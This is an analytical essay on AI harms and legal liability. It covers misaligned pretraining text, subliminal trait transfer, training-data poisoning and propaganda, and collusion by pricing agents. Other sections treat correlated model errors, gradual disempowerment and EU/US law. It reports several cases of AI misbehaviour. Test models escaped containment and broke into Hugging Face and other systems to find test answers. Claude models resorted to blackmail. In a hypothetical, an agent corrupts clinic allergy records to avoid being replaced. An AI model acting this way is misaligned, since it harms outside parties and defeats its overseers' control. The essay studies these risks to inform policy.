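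Pretraining text might also make a bad habit learned later spread further. Training a model in one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this with small models and artificial data. On the harder of its tasks, more misaligned pretraining data increased the spread. The ratio of the effect on other tasks to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. No one knows whether this happens in models trained on real text, and Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents did not protect against such spreading.

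There is now good evidence that a developer can improve a model's defaults by adding well-chosen text. The pollution argument depends on a different claim, that the web's existing stories about bad AI still harm models after thorough safety training, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Reasons not to worry

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a personal interest in this debate. Its scenario *AI 2027* features an AI that secretly works against its developers, and some readers complained that publishing it might help to produce such an AI. Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on the scenario.

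AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, rather than a robot in a film. The group expected reasoning training to grow from 1–10 per cent of a model's computing power to about half by 2026, and guessed that its influence on the model's values would grow too. The group also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which Claude became more likely to cheat at tasks after training on fake documents about how often Claude cheats, but later training that addressed the model's behaviour sharply reduced the effect.

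The group's practical reasons don't depend on this. One more scenario would be a tiny share of the training text, and developers can leave such text out if it proves harmful. If bad stories make models worse, good stories should make them better, which would be excellent news. And a company has already failed at alignment if it turns on a superintelligence and has to hope that nobody wrote a story that would make it misaligned.

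OpenAI's result supports the claim about post-training, but Anthropic's makes it look too strong. The essay used Claude 4 as its example, and Kutasov and colleagues later blamed blackmail by Claude 4 models on this kind of fallback. A reader had raised that possibility in the comments under the essay.

Any one text is a tiny share of a model's training data, which is a good reason for its writer to publish it. But the herder in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" could say the same about adding one more cow, so this argument doesn't show that all the texts together are harmless. The argument for leaving text out of training data is stronger, because a developer can remove a million stories from its own data without asking any author to stop writing.

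### Subliminal learning

Removing documents works only if the developer can recognise which ones to remove. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through seemingly unrelated data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and trained a copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment through numbers.

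Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase ordinary sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and two AI judges checked that the meaning hadn't changed. Student models trained on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than those trained on a neutral teacher's. The effect was still 18 points when every sentence the teacher paraphrased was hostile to dolphins, so someone checking the training data for a love of dolphins would have found the opposite. However, the effect was strong for only two of the five animals they tried.

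*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed that subliminal learning occurs but found the effect very uneven. Training one model, Qwen, on a biased teacher model's output raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as a favourite politician from 0.06 per cent to about 78 per cent. Another model, Ministral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

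Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) cast the most doubt on subliminal learning in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. After one version of the training, Qwen named wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 13 per cent without them, compared with 9 per cent before training. Gisler and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works, so their results may or may not have the same cause.

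Pretraining on the web differs from these experiments in nearly every respect. It trains all the weights on text from many models and people, while the evidence for subliminal learning comes mostly from a teacher and student that started as the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that a trait faded slowly as it passed down a line of models, but leaves open whether traits would survive in a mixture of data from many sources. For now, the risk is mainly to companies that train a model on the output of their own earlier one, or that build on the same open-weight model as each other.

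Defences exist, but rewriting the data isn't a reliable one. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that paraphrasing often left the trait intact, while changing the training method weakened the trait and kept most of the useful learning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that detects and blocks the transfer without making the student model worse at its task.

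### Planted documents and propaganda

Some people write text to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden fault, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. The larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this didn't dilute the effect. An attacker therefore might not need to control a noticeable share of the web. However, the fault in the main experiment was harmless, and in a smaller test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar one. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

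The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that use AI tools to publish propaganda in huge quantities. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, reports that the Common Crawl archive held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Their presence in the archive doesn't prove that any model learned from them. The lab got one of Meta's models to reproduce an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but failed to do the same for another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive.

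Chatbots also search the web while they answer, and studies disagree widely on how often they repeat propaganda. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots in April 2025 and found that 5 per cent of 416 answers supported false Kremlin claims. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, a group that tracks disinformation, puts the figure at about 70 per cent for two newer models. GDI asked only about contested topics with little mainstream coverage, while the earlier study included claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

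The sources that AI search assistants cite also vary with language. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 of their answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The researchers attribute this mainly to how the assistants find sources. That is much easier to fix than contaminated training, because a company can block a website from its search results the same day, whereas removing what a model has learned may require retraining it.

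### Who would pay?

Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent manages the records of a clinic in Porto. It reads an email about plans to replace it and corrupts the allergy records to make the switch look dangerous. An allergic patient gets penicillin and nearly dies. Experts suspect that the agent's model learned this behaviour from thousands of stories about scheming computers, some written by novelists and the rest generated by a website using another company's chatbot.

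The novelists broke no duty to the patient, and each could point out that the model would have turned out the same without their book. Someone who planted documents to make models fail would have a much weaker defence, but they would first have to be identified.

The company behind the chatbot sold a working product, since a customer asked for stories and got them. Under the European directive, the stories are information rather than a product, so they can't be defective. The company's position would be less clear if it had sold the text as training data, because a court might then have to decide whether the data was a component of the later model.

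That leaves the developer of the later model, who chose the data, trained the model and sold it. Like the father in the heating example, the patient has a good claim even though nobody intended the behaviour. She doesn't have to show where the model learned it.

The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the model. That became harder to argue once the 2026 experiments were public, although a defence lawyer would certainly cite OpenAI's results. In an American court, the patient could say that adding good documents late in training was a cheap precaution. The developer could reply that OpenAI tried this and saw little benefit.

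To make whoever supplied the stories pay instead, the developer would have to prove that the stories caused the behaviour. The direct way to do this is to retrain the model without them. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and their model was far smaller than any leading one.

Once someone has been injured, product law therefore works better than the long chain of causes might suggest. It doesn't cover a model that web text has made slightly more likely to deceive but that hasn't yet injured anyone.

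### Is it enough for each developer to filter?

A developer can clean its training text before using it, unlike people breathing a city's smoky air. The developer would also be the one held liable, and it knows what the model is for and can test the result. If a filter misses something, the developer can add better documents or improve post-training. On this view, which is close to the AI Futures Project's, the web can stay as it is and no one needs to discourage novelists or safety researchers.

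The case for having developers filter their training data, rather than restricting what people write, is strong when the text is easy to recognise. Rules on what people may write about AI would interfere with free expression, hinder the research that finds these problems, and come too late for everything already published. Developers may not want to remove all of this text, because a model that helps with safety research needs to know how models can fail. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding examples of AI behaving well than from removing discussion of AI.

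Filtering works less well when a developer can't see the problem in the text. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced the training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. A developer can do this for data it generates itself. For text from the web, it would need other companies to record which model wrote what, but the EU's labelling duty requires only a mark showing that AI generated the text.

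Developers also have too little reason to search for planted text on their own. Suppose tracing all the websites in a propaganda campaign costs €1 million, and the list is worth €300,000 to each of ten developers. Together they would gain €2 million after costs, but none of them would pay for the list alone. GDI proposes a shared exclusion list of sites that researchers have attributed to hostile states. Whoever maintains the list could exclude a site based on who runs it, without ruling on each article. They would still have to decide which states and sites belong on the list, and they would need a way to correct mistakes.

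Some developers may not filter much. DFRLab expects smaller companies and open-weight projects to rely most on public archives and to check them least. A school that uses a tutor built on such a model can't inspect the training data or know that a larger company removed the same pages two years earlier.

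## Harm from many AI systems together, with no single culprit

Even if a developer filters its training text, tests its model and fixes every fault it finds, the model can still do harm in combination with other companies' models. Product law is least suited to this kind of harm because it depends on finding a defective product, and there may not be one.

Suppose five companies sell AI agents that set prices for petrol stations. Each agent does what its maker promised. It earns as much as it can for its own station, stays within the law and never contacts a rival. But every agent learns that when it cuts its price, the station across the road does the same, so it stops cutting. Petrol settles at 2 cents a litre more than it would cost if the stations competed properly. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year pays an extra €20, and ten million such drivers pay an extra €200 million.

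A nurse in Graz who wants her €20 back has no claim under the European product directive, which doesn't cover purely financial loss. Even if it did, she would have to show that a particular agent caused the loss, which usually means showing that she would have paid less without it. If the price stays high as long as at least three of the five companies' agents keep it up, she can't show this for any one of them, because the other four would have kept the price where it was. Each company can truthfully say that its agent cost her nothing, so the five contributions, measured one at a time, add up to zero even though the drivers lose €200 million. A pollution-style charge based on the harm that one more agent does would also come to zero.

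She also doesn't know whom to sue, because she filled up at fourteen stations last year, several of them changed software, and her receipts don't list the vendor. A collective action could spread the legal costs over ten million drivers, but they would all have the same problems of proof. Competition law seems to fit better, though cartel rules in Europe and the United States generally require evidence that companies agreed or coordinated. In 2024, when the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, it could cite private data that landlords had shared through the company, but agents that only read the prices on one another's signs leave no such evidence.

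### Different models, same mistakes

The Lyon company's CV software could reject the same qualified applicants everywhere they applied. Employers could avoid this by buying from different vendors, but only if the vendors' models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to share a wrong answer. The same was true of more accurate models, even when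 different companies had built them.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) questions how much such figures prove, arguing that any claim that models agree too much depends on how much agreement researchers would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions. But if the same fifth of the questions were too hard for any model, the figure would be 100 per cent, even though neither model had influenced the other. Kim and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. However, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so independent models may still choose the same one.

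The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers picked at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that is fair, because good judges would agree that some applicants suit the job badly. If 20 perfect judges ranked the same applicants for the same job, 75 per cent of the applicants would get no interview.

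Other results from the simulation make shared models look less harmful. When each employer could fill only one job, successful applicants got employers they liked better if every employer used the same model, because those with offers had several to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Sharing therefore reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Employers did best with the latest models, which were more accurate, even though those models' mistakes overlapped more than those of randomly chosen models.

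Shared mistakes do more damage when people count on several models to catch one another's errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of agents running the same model matched across 50 forecasting questions. The correlation, ρ, was about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

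so ten agents were worth about 1.4. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but the extra nine agents brought no visible benefit.

Developers who use one model to check another have a similar problem, which matters for alignment. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Loss of variety in web text might make this worse. In *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), three small models from American, Chinese and French companies read and added to a shared pool of posts about Bitcoin. After 60 rounds their answers were nearly identical, though the study tested only one question.

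### Prices that nobody chose

Even simple petrol agents can keep prices high, because they react to a rival's price cut so quickly that cutting is no longer worthwhile. Suppose two stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns €1,500 a day until the other follows. If the rival takes a week to follow, the first station gains €3,500 from cutting. If the rival's agent checks prices every ten minutes, the gain is about €3.50, and after that both stations earn €400 a day less than they did at the high price for as long as the price war lasts.

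*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) traces this research back to a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which simple programs learned to set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs typically earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, but only after hundreds of thousands of rounds.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. This happened partly because the agents avoided moves that could start a price war. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high prices went.

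Assad, Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real market, among German petrol stations that adopted pricing software from about 2017, before language models were good enough to set prices. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. A single station without it therefore kept margins from rising, whereas in the invented case the price stays high even if two of the five companies drop out.

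A regulator could try to certify pricing agents by testing them against one another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites one paper arguing that the risk of collusion justifies certification, and another on how fragile collusion between AI agents is. If four versions of each of the five petrol agents were in use, the regulator would have 4⁵, or 1,024, possible line-ups to test. A station owner could still change the outcome after the tests by rewording an agent's instructions.

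### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government bit by bit, even if no AI seizes power and no single breakthrough occurs. Institutions serve people partly because they need them, as companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. A strike by dockers who handle all of a port's cargo stops the port, but if machines handle 95 per cent of the cargo, the strike delays only one container in twenty and the owners can wait.

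The losses in different areas can reinforce one another. Owners who no longer pay dockers have more money for lobbying, and a government that taxes machines instead of wages has less to fear from angry dockers. This can happen even if no one wants it, because a port that refuses to automate loses ships to one that does. Each system can do exactly what its owner asks, so testing each one for misalignment would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become practically irreversible, and that preventing it will take international coordination and comprehensive regulation.

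The evidence for this is much thinner than for shared mistakes or pricing agents. Nobody has measured the process as a whole, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people gradually lose power. Unions, courts and elections can interrupt this process, and voters who notice that a ministry has stopped responding to them may punish the minister while their votes still have an effect.

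People also have power that doesn't depend on their work. Pensioners are influential voters in most rich countries, though few have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still depend on younger people's work, so pensioners' influence is weak evidence about a country that needs almost no one's work. AI might also give ordinary people more influence, for instance by helping tenants contest evictions, but landlords can buy the same help or better.

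The theory is also hard to test. Governments that stop listening to their citizens after automating would support it, but those that keep listening may not have automated enough to count against it. Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes on wages. Political scientists have disagreed for decades about whether oil makes governments less democratic.

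### Dividing the bill by market share

Courts have dealt before with people who couldn't say which company had injured them. From the 1940s American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters developed cancer many years later, when nobody could say whose pills their mothers had taken. About 200 companies had made the drug to much the same formula. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let Judith Sindell sue without identifying the maker, provided that she sued companies which together had sold a substantial share of the DES. Each would then owe

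its share of the market × the total damages

unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills in question. Under this rule, a company with 40 per cent of the petrol agents would owe the drivers €80 million and one with 5 per cent would owe €10 million. Nobody would have to work out what prices would have been without each company.

But in *Sindell*, each daughter had been harmed by a single company's defective pills, and the court just didn't know which company's. None of the petrol agents is defective, and the harm comes from all of them together. American courts have also mostly limited market-share liability to interchangeable products, and New York's highest court refused to apply it to handguns. AI companies would argue that their models differ in data, training and safeguards, though a claimant could answer with the evidence that different models often make the same mistakes.

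The rule would better suit a case in which a patient follows dangerous advice about a drug that all the popular chatbots gave, and can't prove which one she asked. Such cases may be rare because chatbot companies usually keep records of conversations. Drug companies in the 1950s had no similar records.

### Public nuisance, from opioids to chatbots

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the safe use of a road. A state can ask a court to order abatement, which means making those responsible stop and pay to fix the problem. The state doesn't have to match each victim to a company, and a company may be liable for contributing to a problem that others also helped cause.

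American states, counties and cities brought public nuisance claims against companies that made or sold opioid painkillers, with mixed results. A judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay Oklahoma $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law doesn't cover the making and selling of lawful products. In 2024 Ohio's supreme court ruled that the state's product liability statute barred a claim on which two counties had won about $650 million from pharmacy chains. By then, opioid companies had agreed to pay more than $50 billion in settlements across the country, far more than the lawsuits brought in through judgments that survived appeal.

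In August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $567 million for programmes to treat and prevent mental illness in young people. The order answered the state's nuisance claim (Lopez, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*, 2026). The judge likened Meta's platforms to factories (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). He called them a "significant contributing factor" in the state's youth mental health crisis (The Piñon Post, *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund*, 2026), so other companies' contributions didn't excuse Meta. But he refused to order changes to its algorithms because of free-speech law and Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta said it would appeal.

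Including earlier penalties, Meta owed New Mexico $942 million. *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the company's 2025 profit at about $60 billion, so it earned that much in less than six days. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) mentions an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, which is nearly a third of a year's profit and more likely to change what the company does.

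At least two states have made nuisance claims against an AI company. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of harming public health, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence and causes addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. The complaint also calls ChatGPT a defective product. California sued on 16 November over OpenAI agents that escaped from testing and attacked other organisations' computers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, governments, businesses and ordinary computer users shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Both cases are at an early stage.

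The harms in these complaints are spread over millions of people, but OpenAI is the only AI developer that either state is suing. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that the suit singles it out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab." That might be a reason to sue the other labs too. Florida will have the harder job of separating OpenAI's effect on teenagers from the effects of rival chatbots, social media and everything else in their lives. Neither case would help the drivers buying petrol much, since courts don't usually treat a low price as a public right.

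### Europe's duty to look for systemic risks

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators act without first finding a defect or an injured person. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Their operators must assess and then reduce their services' systemic risks, including those to elections, public health and children, and undergo independent audits. On 31 August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot it has classified this way, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

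It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the decision rests on 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function, though many conversations involve no search. OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for counting ordinary chat as one. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that chat might fall outside. In that case, the designation might not cover a teenager's nightly conversations with ChatGPT about her problems, since these may never trigger a search.

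The Act also gives approved researchers access to company data. AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The investigation could produce evidence about a cumulative harm that no individual reader or newspaper could collect.

However, each company assesses only its own service. Five chatbots with 40 million users each could reach up to 200 million people without any of them meeting the threshold. The petrol agents aren't platforms or search engines, so the Act doesn't apply to them no matter how many drivers they affect.

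### Making governments share liability

Sometimes several AI systems affect people through a single institution, which an injured person can identify. Trikanad (2025), in *Regulating AI Beyond Product Liability*, considers governments that use AI to make decisions such as who receives benefits. If only the developer is liable, officials can blame the software when something goes wrong, and they have a reason to buy systems instead of building their own. Trikanad proposes making the developer and the government body jointly liable, and also holding governments accountable for uses the developer didn't intend.

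Suppose a city buys one company's software to detect benefit fraud, another's to make payments and a third's to answer the phone. The first wrongly flags a mother, the second stops her housing benefit, and the third can't correct the mistake. Each product works within its stated error rate. If the city is jointly liable, she can sue it for the whole loss without finding out which system was most to blame, and the city can try to recover some of the money from the vendors. Joint liability also gives the city a reason to keep staff who understand the decisions and can reverse them, which would slow the loss of human influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

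Joint liability would also address Terren's complaint that the AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and a small recruitment platform in the same risk class, without checking whether either can manage the risks. If employers were liable too, those that managed the risks badly would pay more often. Governments would have less incentive to manage the risks well, because taxpayers would provide the money. Joint liability also would not help when the effects combine only in the victim's finances, as they do for the petrol drivers.

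### Are there usually a few large contributors?

Supporters of product rules can answer that most large harms have a few large contributors, and that a legislature can put duties on them by name. In her lawsuit over the drug DES, Judith Sindell alleged that six or seven of the 200 manufacturers had made 90 per cent of it. Many companies once sold lead paint in California, but three of them paid the $305 million that settled the state's main nuisance case over it in 2019. AI may be more concentrated than it looks, because competing companies often build on the same model.

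One common measure of concentration adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares. If the five petrol companies have 20 per cent each, the total is 5 × 20², or 2,000. But if four of them run their agents on the same developer's model, that model sets 80 per cent of the prices, and the total for models is 80² + 20², or 6,800. A regulator could change most petrol prices in the country with one product rule requiring that developer to make its model ignore rivals' likely reactions when it sets prices.

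This answer is convincing for pricing agents and shared mistakes, if someone can identify the underlying models. It works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can run without telling the developer. It doesn't really work for gradual disempowerment, where the contributors include every port, ministry and employer that finds AI cheaper than people.

Data could settle much of this. Regulators would need to know which model is behind each important decision. They should measure each model's use by decisions rather than sales, because a cheap model may screen more CVs than an expensive one. Vendors could report this confidentially. Researchers would also need to run the models on the same real cases and compare the results with human answers, to separate shared mistakes from cases that are hard for everyone. They would need records from before AI as well, because petrol stations, for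 example, matched one another's prices long before they used AI agents to do it.

A regulator could test causation with an experiment. It could randomly choose 500 similar towns where all five companies' petrol agents operate. For three months, it would switch off one company's agents in 100 towns, two companies' in another 100, and so on up to four, leaving the last 100 towns alone. If the extra 2 cents a litre fell by about 0.4 cents for each company switched off, each company would be doing its own measurable harm, and the regulator could charge it for that. If prices didn't move until the third company's agents were switched off, charging each company for its separate effect would achieve nothing, and the regulator would have to set a rule for all of them together.

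No one could switch off a country's ministries in the same way, but a government could publish how many benefit decisions a person reviewed, how often that person overruled the software, and how many appeals succeeded. If officials overruled 8 per cent of decisions in the first year and 0.5 per cent five years later, the software might have improved or the officials might have stopped checking. Independent experts could find out which by deciding a random sample of the cases again.

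## Harm from models that were never released

The drivers in the petrol example couldn't say which company had cost them money. When a model breaks into somebody's computers during a test, its developer is easier to identify, but can argue that it hadn't supplied the model to anyone. Product law usually applies only once a product has been supplied, so it may not cover a model that its developer was still testing or never meant to sell.

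### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' real systems. The table lists the best-known incidents, as described by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (LawAI), by Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), and by Soares.

| When | Developer | Affected organisations |
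|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | RubyGems, which distributes packages of code in the Ruby language |
| June | OpenAI | An Australian government health portal |
| July | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Disclosed around the end of July | Anthropic | Three organisations |
| Disclosed on 18 September | Google | Three companies |

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of harm from unreleased models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

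*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives a timeline compiled from published accounts. On 26 May an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission but didn't shut them down. By the time of a monitoring alert on 27 June, about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages and files. Staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made partial fixes and resumed the test on 7 July.

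Between 10 and 13 July, 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they copied files and exposed passwords or similar credentials. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without naming a culprit, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. The company found the last active copy on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

In the United States, a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, including California's, have opened inquiries. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after it found that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

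### Does the AI Act apply inside the company?

Article 2(1) of the AI Act treats systems and models differently. A model is essentially a set of weights, and a system is a model plus the software that lets people or programs use it. The Act applies to companies that place systems on the EU market or put them into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

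*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) argues that the Act nevertheless covers much internal use. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU, so the Act could apply to a developer that gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A model can do little without software around it, so few internally used models would fall outside the Act.

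Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply when a company used a narrow, fairly weak system internally but not when it used its most capable general model.

However, few people would say that a company has put a model on the market by letting its own staff use it. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exemption for an agent that organizes its internal files, but could hardly claim it for one that writes the code for its next chatbot.

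Two research exemptions complicate the question further. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because Recital 25 deals separately with research aimed at products. To tell the two apart, he borrows from REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work that uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions that limit human and environmental exposure. It classes scaling up a production process as product research and treats it differently.

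By analogy, the AI Act would exempt a small model that researchers train to hide a goal so that they can practise finding that goal, but not a model that a company uses to make its training process more efficient. Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has problems, since the particle collider at CERN is enormous yet plainly scientific, and a discovery made out of curiosity may improve next year's product.

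Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data, which seems to describe something a company plans. OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applies because it was running a laboratory test and the containment failed.

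Suppose a developer has offices in San Francisco and Dublin. On Pistillo's reading, the results would be roughly these:

| What the developer does | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased coding agent | Probably |
| The agent runs only in San Francisco, but staff in Dublin use its research | Arguably, because people use its output in the EU |
| Researchers train a small model to study deception and use it for nothing else | No |
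| Testers in San Francisco examine a new model before anyone works with it | No, unless this counts as real-world testing |

The Hugging Face test most resembles the last row, so even if Pistillo is right about internal use, his reading may not cover the kind of incident that made the question urgent.

The European Commission takes a broader view of the most advanced models. It told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired. This works well for a model that the developer later releases in Europe, because regulators can look back at how the company tested it. It is less clear how this works for a model that is never released, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

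### Why OpenAI had to report one incident and perhaps not the next

Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI told the office about the Hugging Face attack, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that whether it had a duty to do so depended partly on luck.

The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical things, and the agents didn't break any. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cases where a model copies itself out of a secure environment. That example suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The guidelines don't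 bind a court, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

The next problem is that the main model was internal, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released Sol on 9 July, one day before the intrusion began. A model's indirect involvement is enough to trigger the duty to report. Once Sol had triggered it, a useful report also had to cover the internal model. If OpenAI had postponed Sol's release by a week, the case for a duty would have been weaker, although the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same. Some lawyers think the release date matters less, because a model intended for the European market must comply from the start of its development.

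OpenAI's other reports don't follow an obvious pattern. Its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on this. It did report that agents had taken over a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

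Bastians and Herbosch want the AI Office to state that attacks by models count, and that near misses count if they show a materially higher risk. They would also extend reporting to purely internal models that have a substantial effect in the EU, though they aren't sure the Act allows this. They also suggest protecting companies that report from penalties, as aviation regulators do. This would probably bring in more reports, but the protection would need limits. Otherwise, a company that ignored three warnings could avoid a fine by reporting them promptly.

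### What American states require

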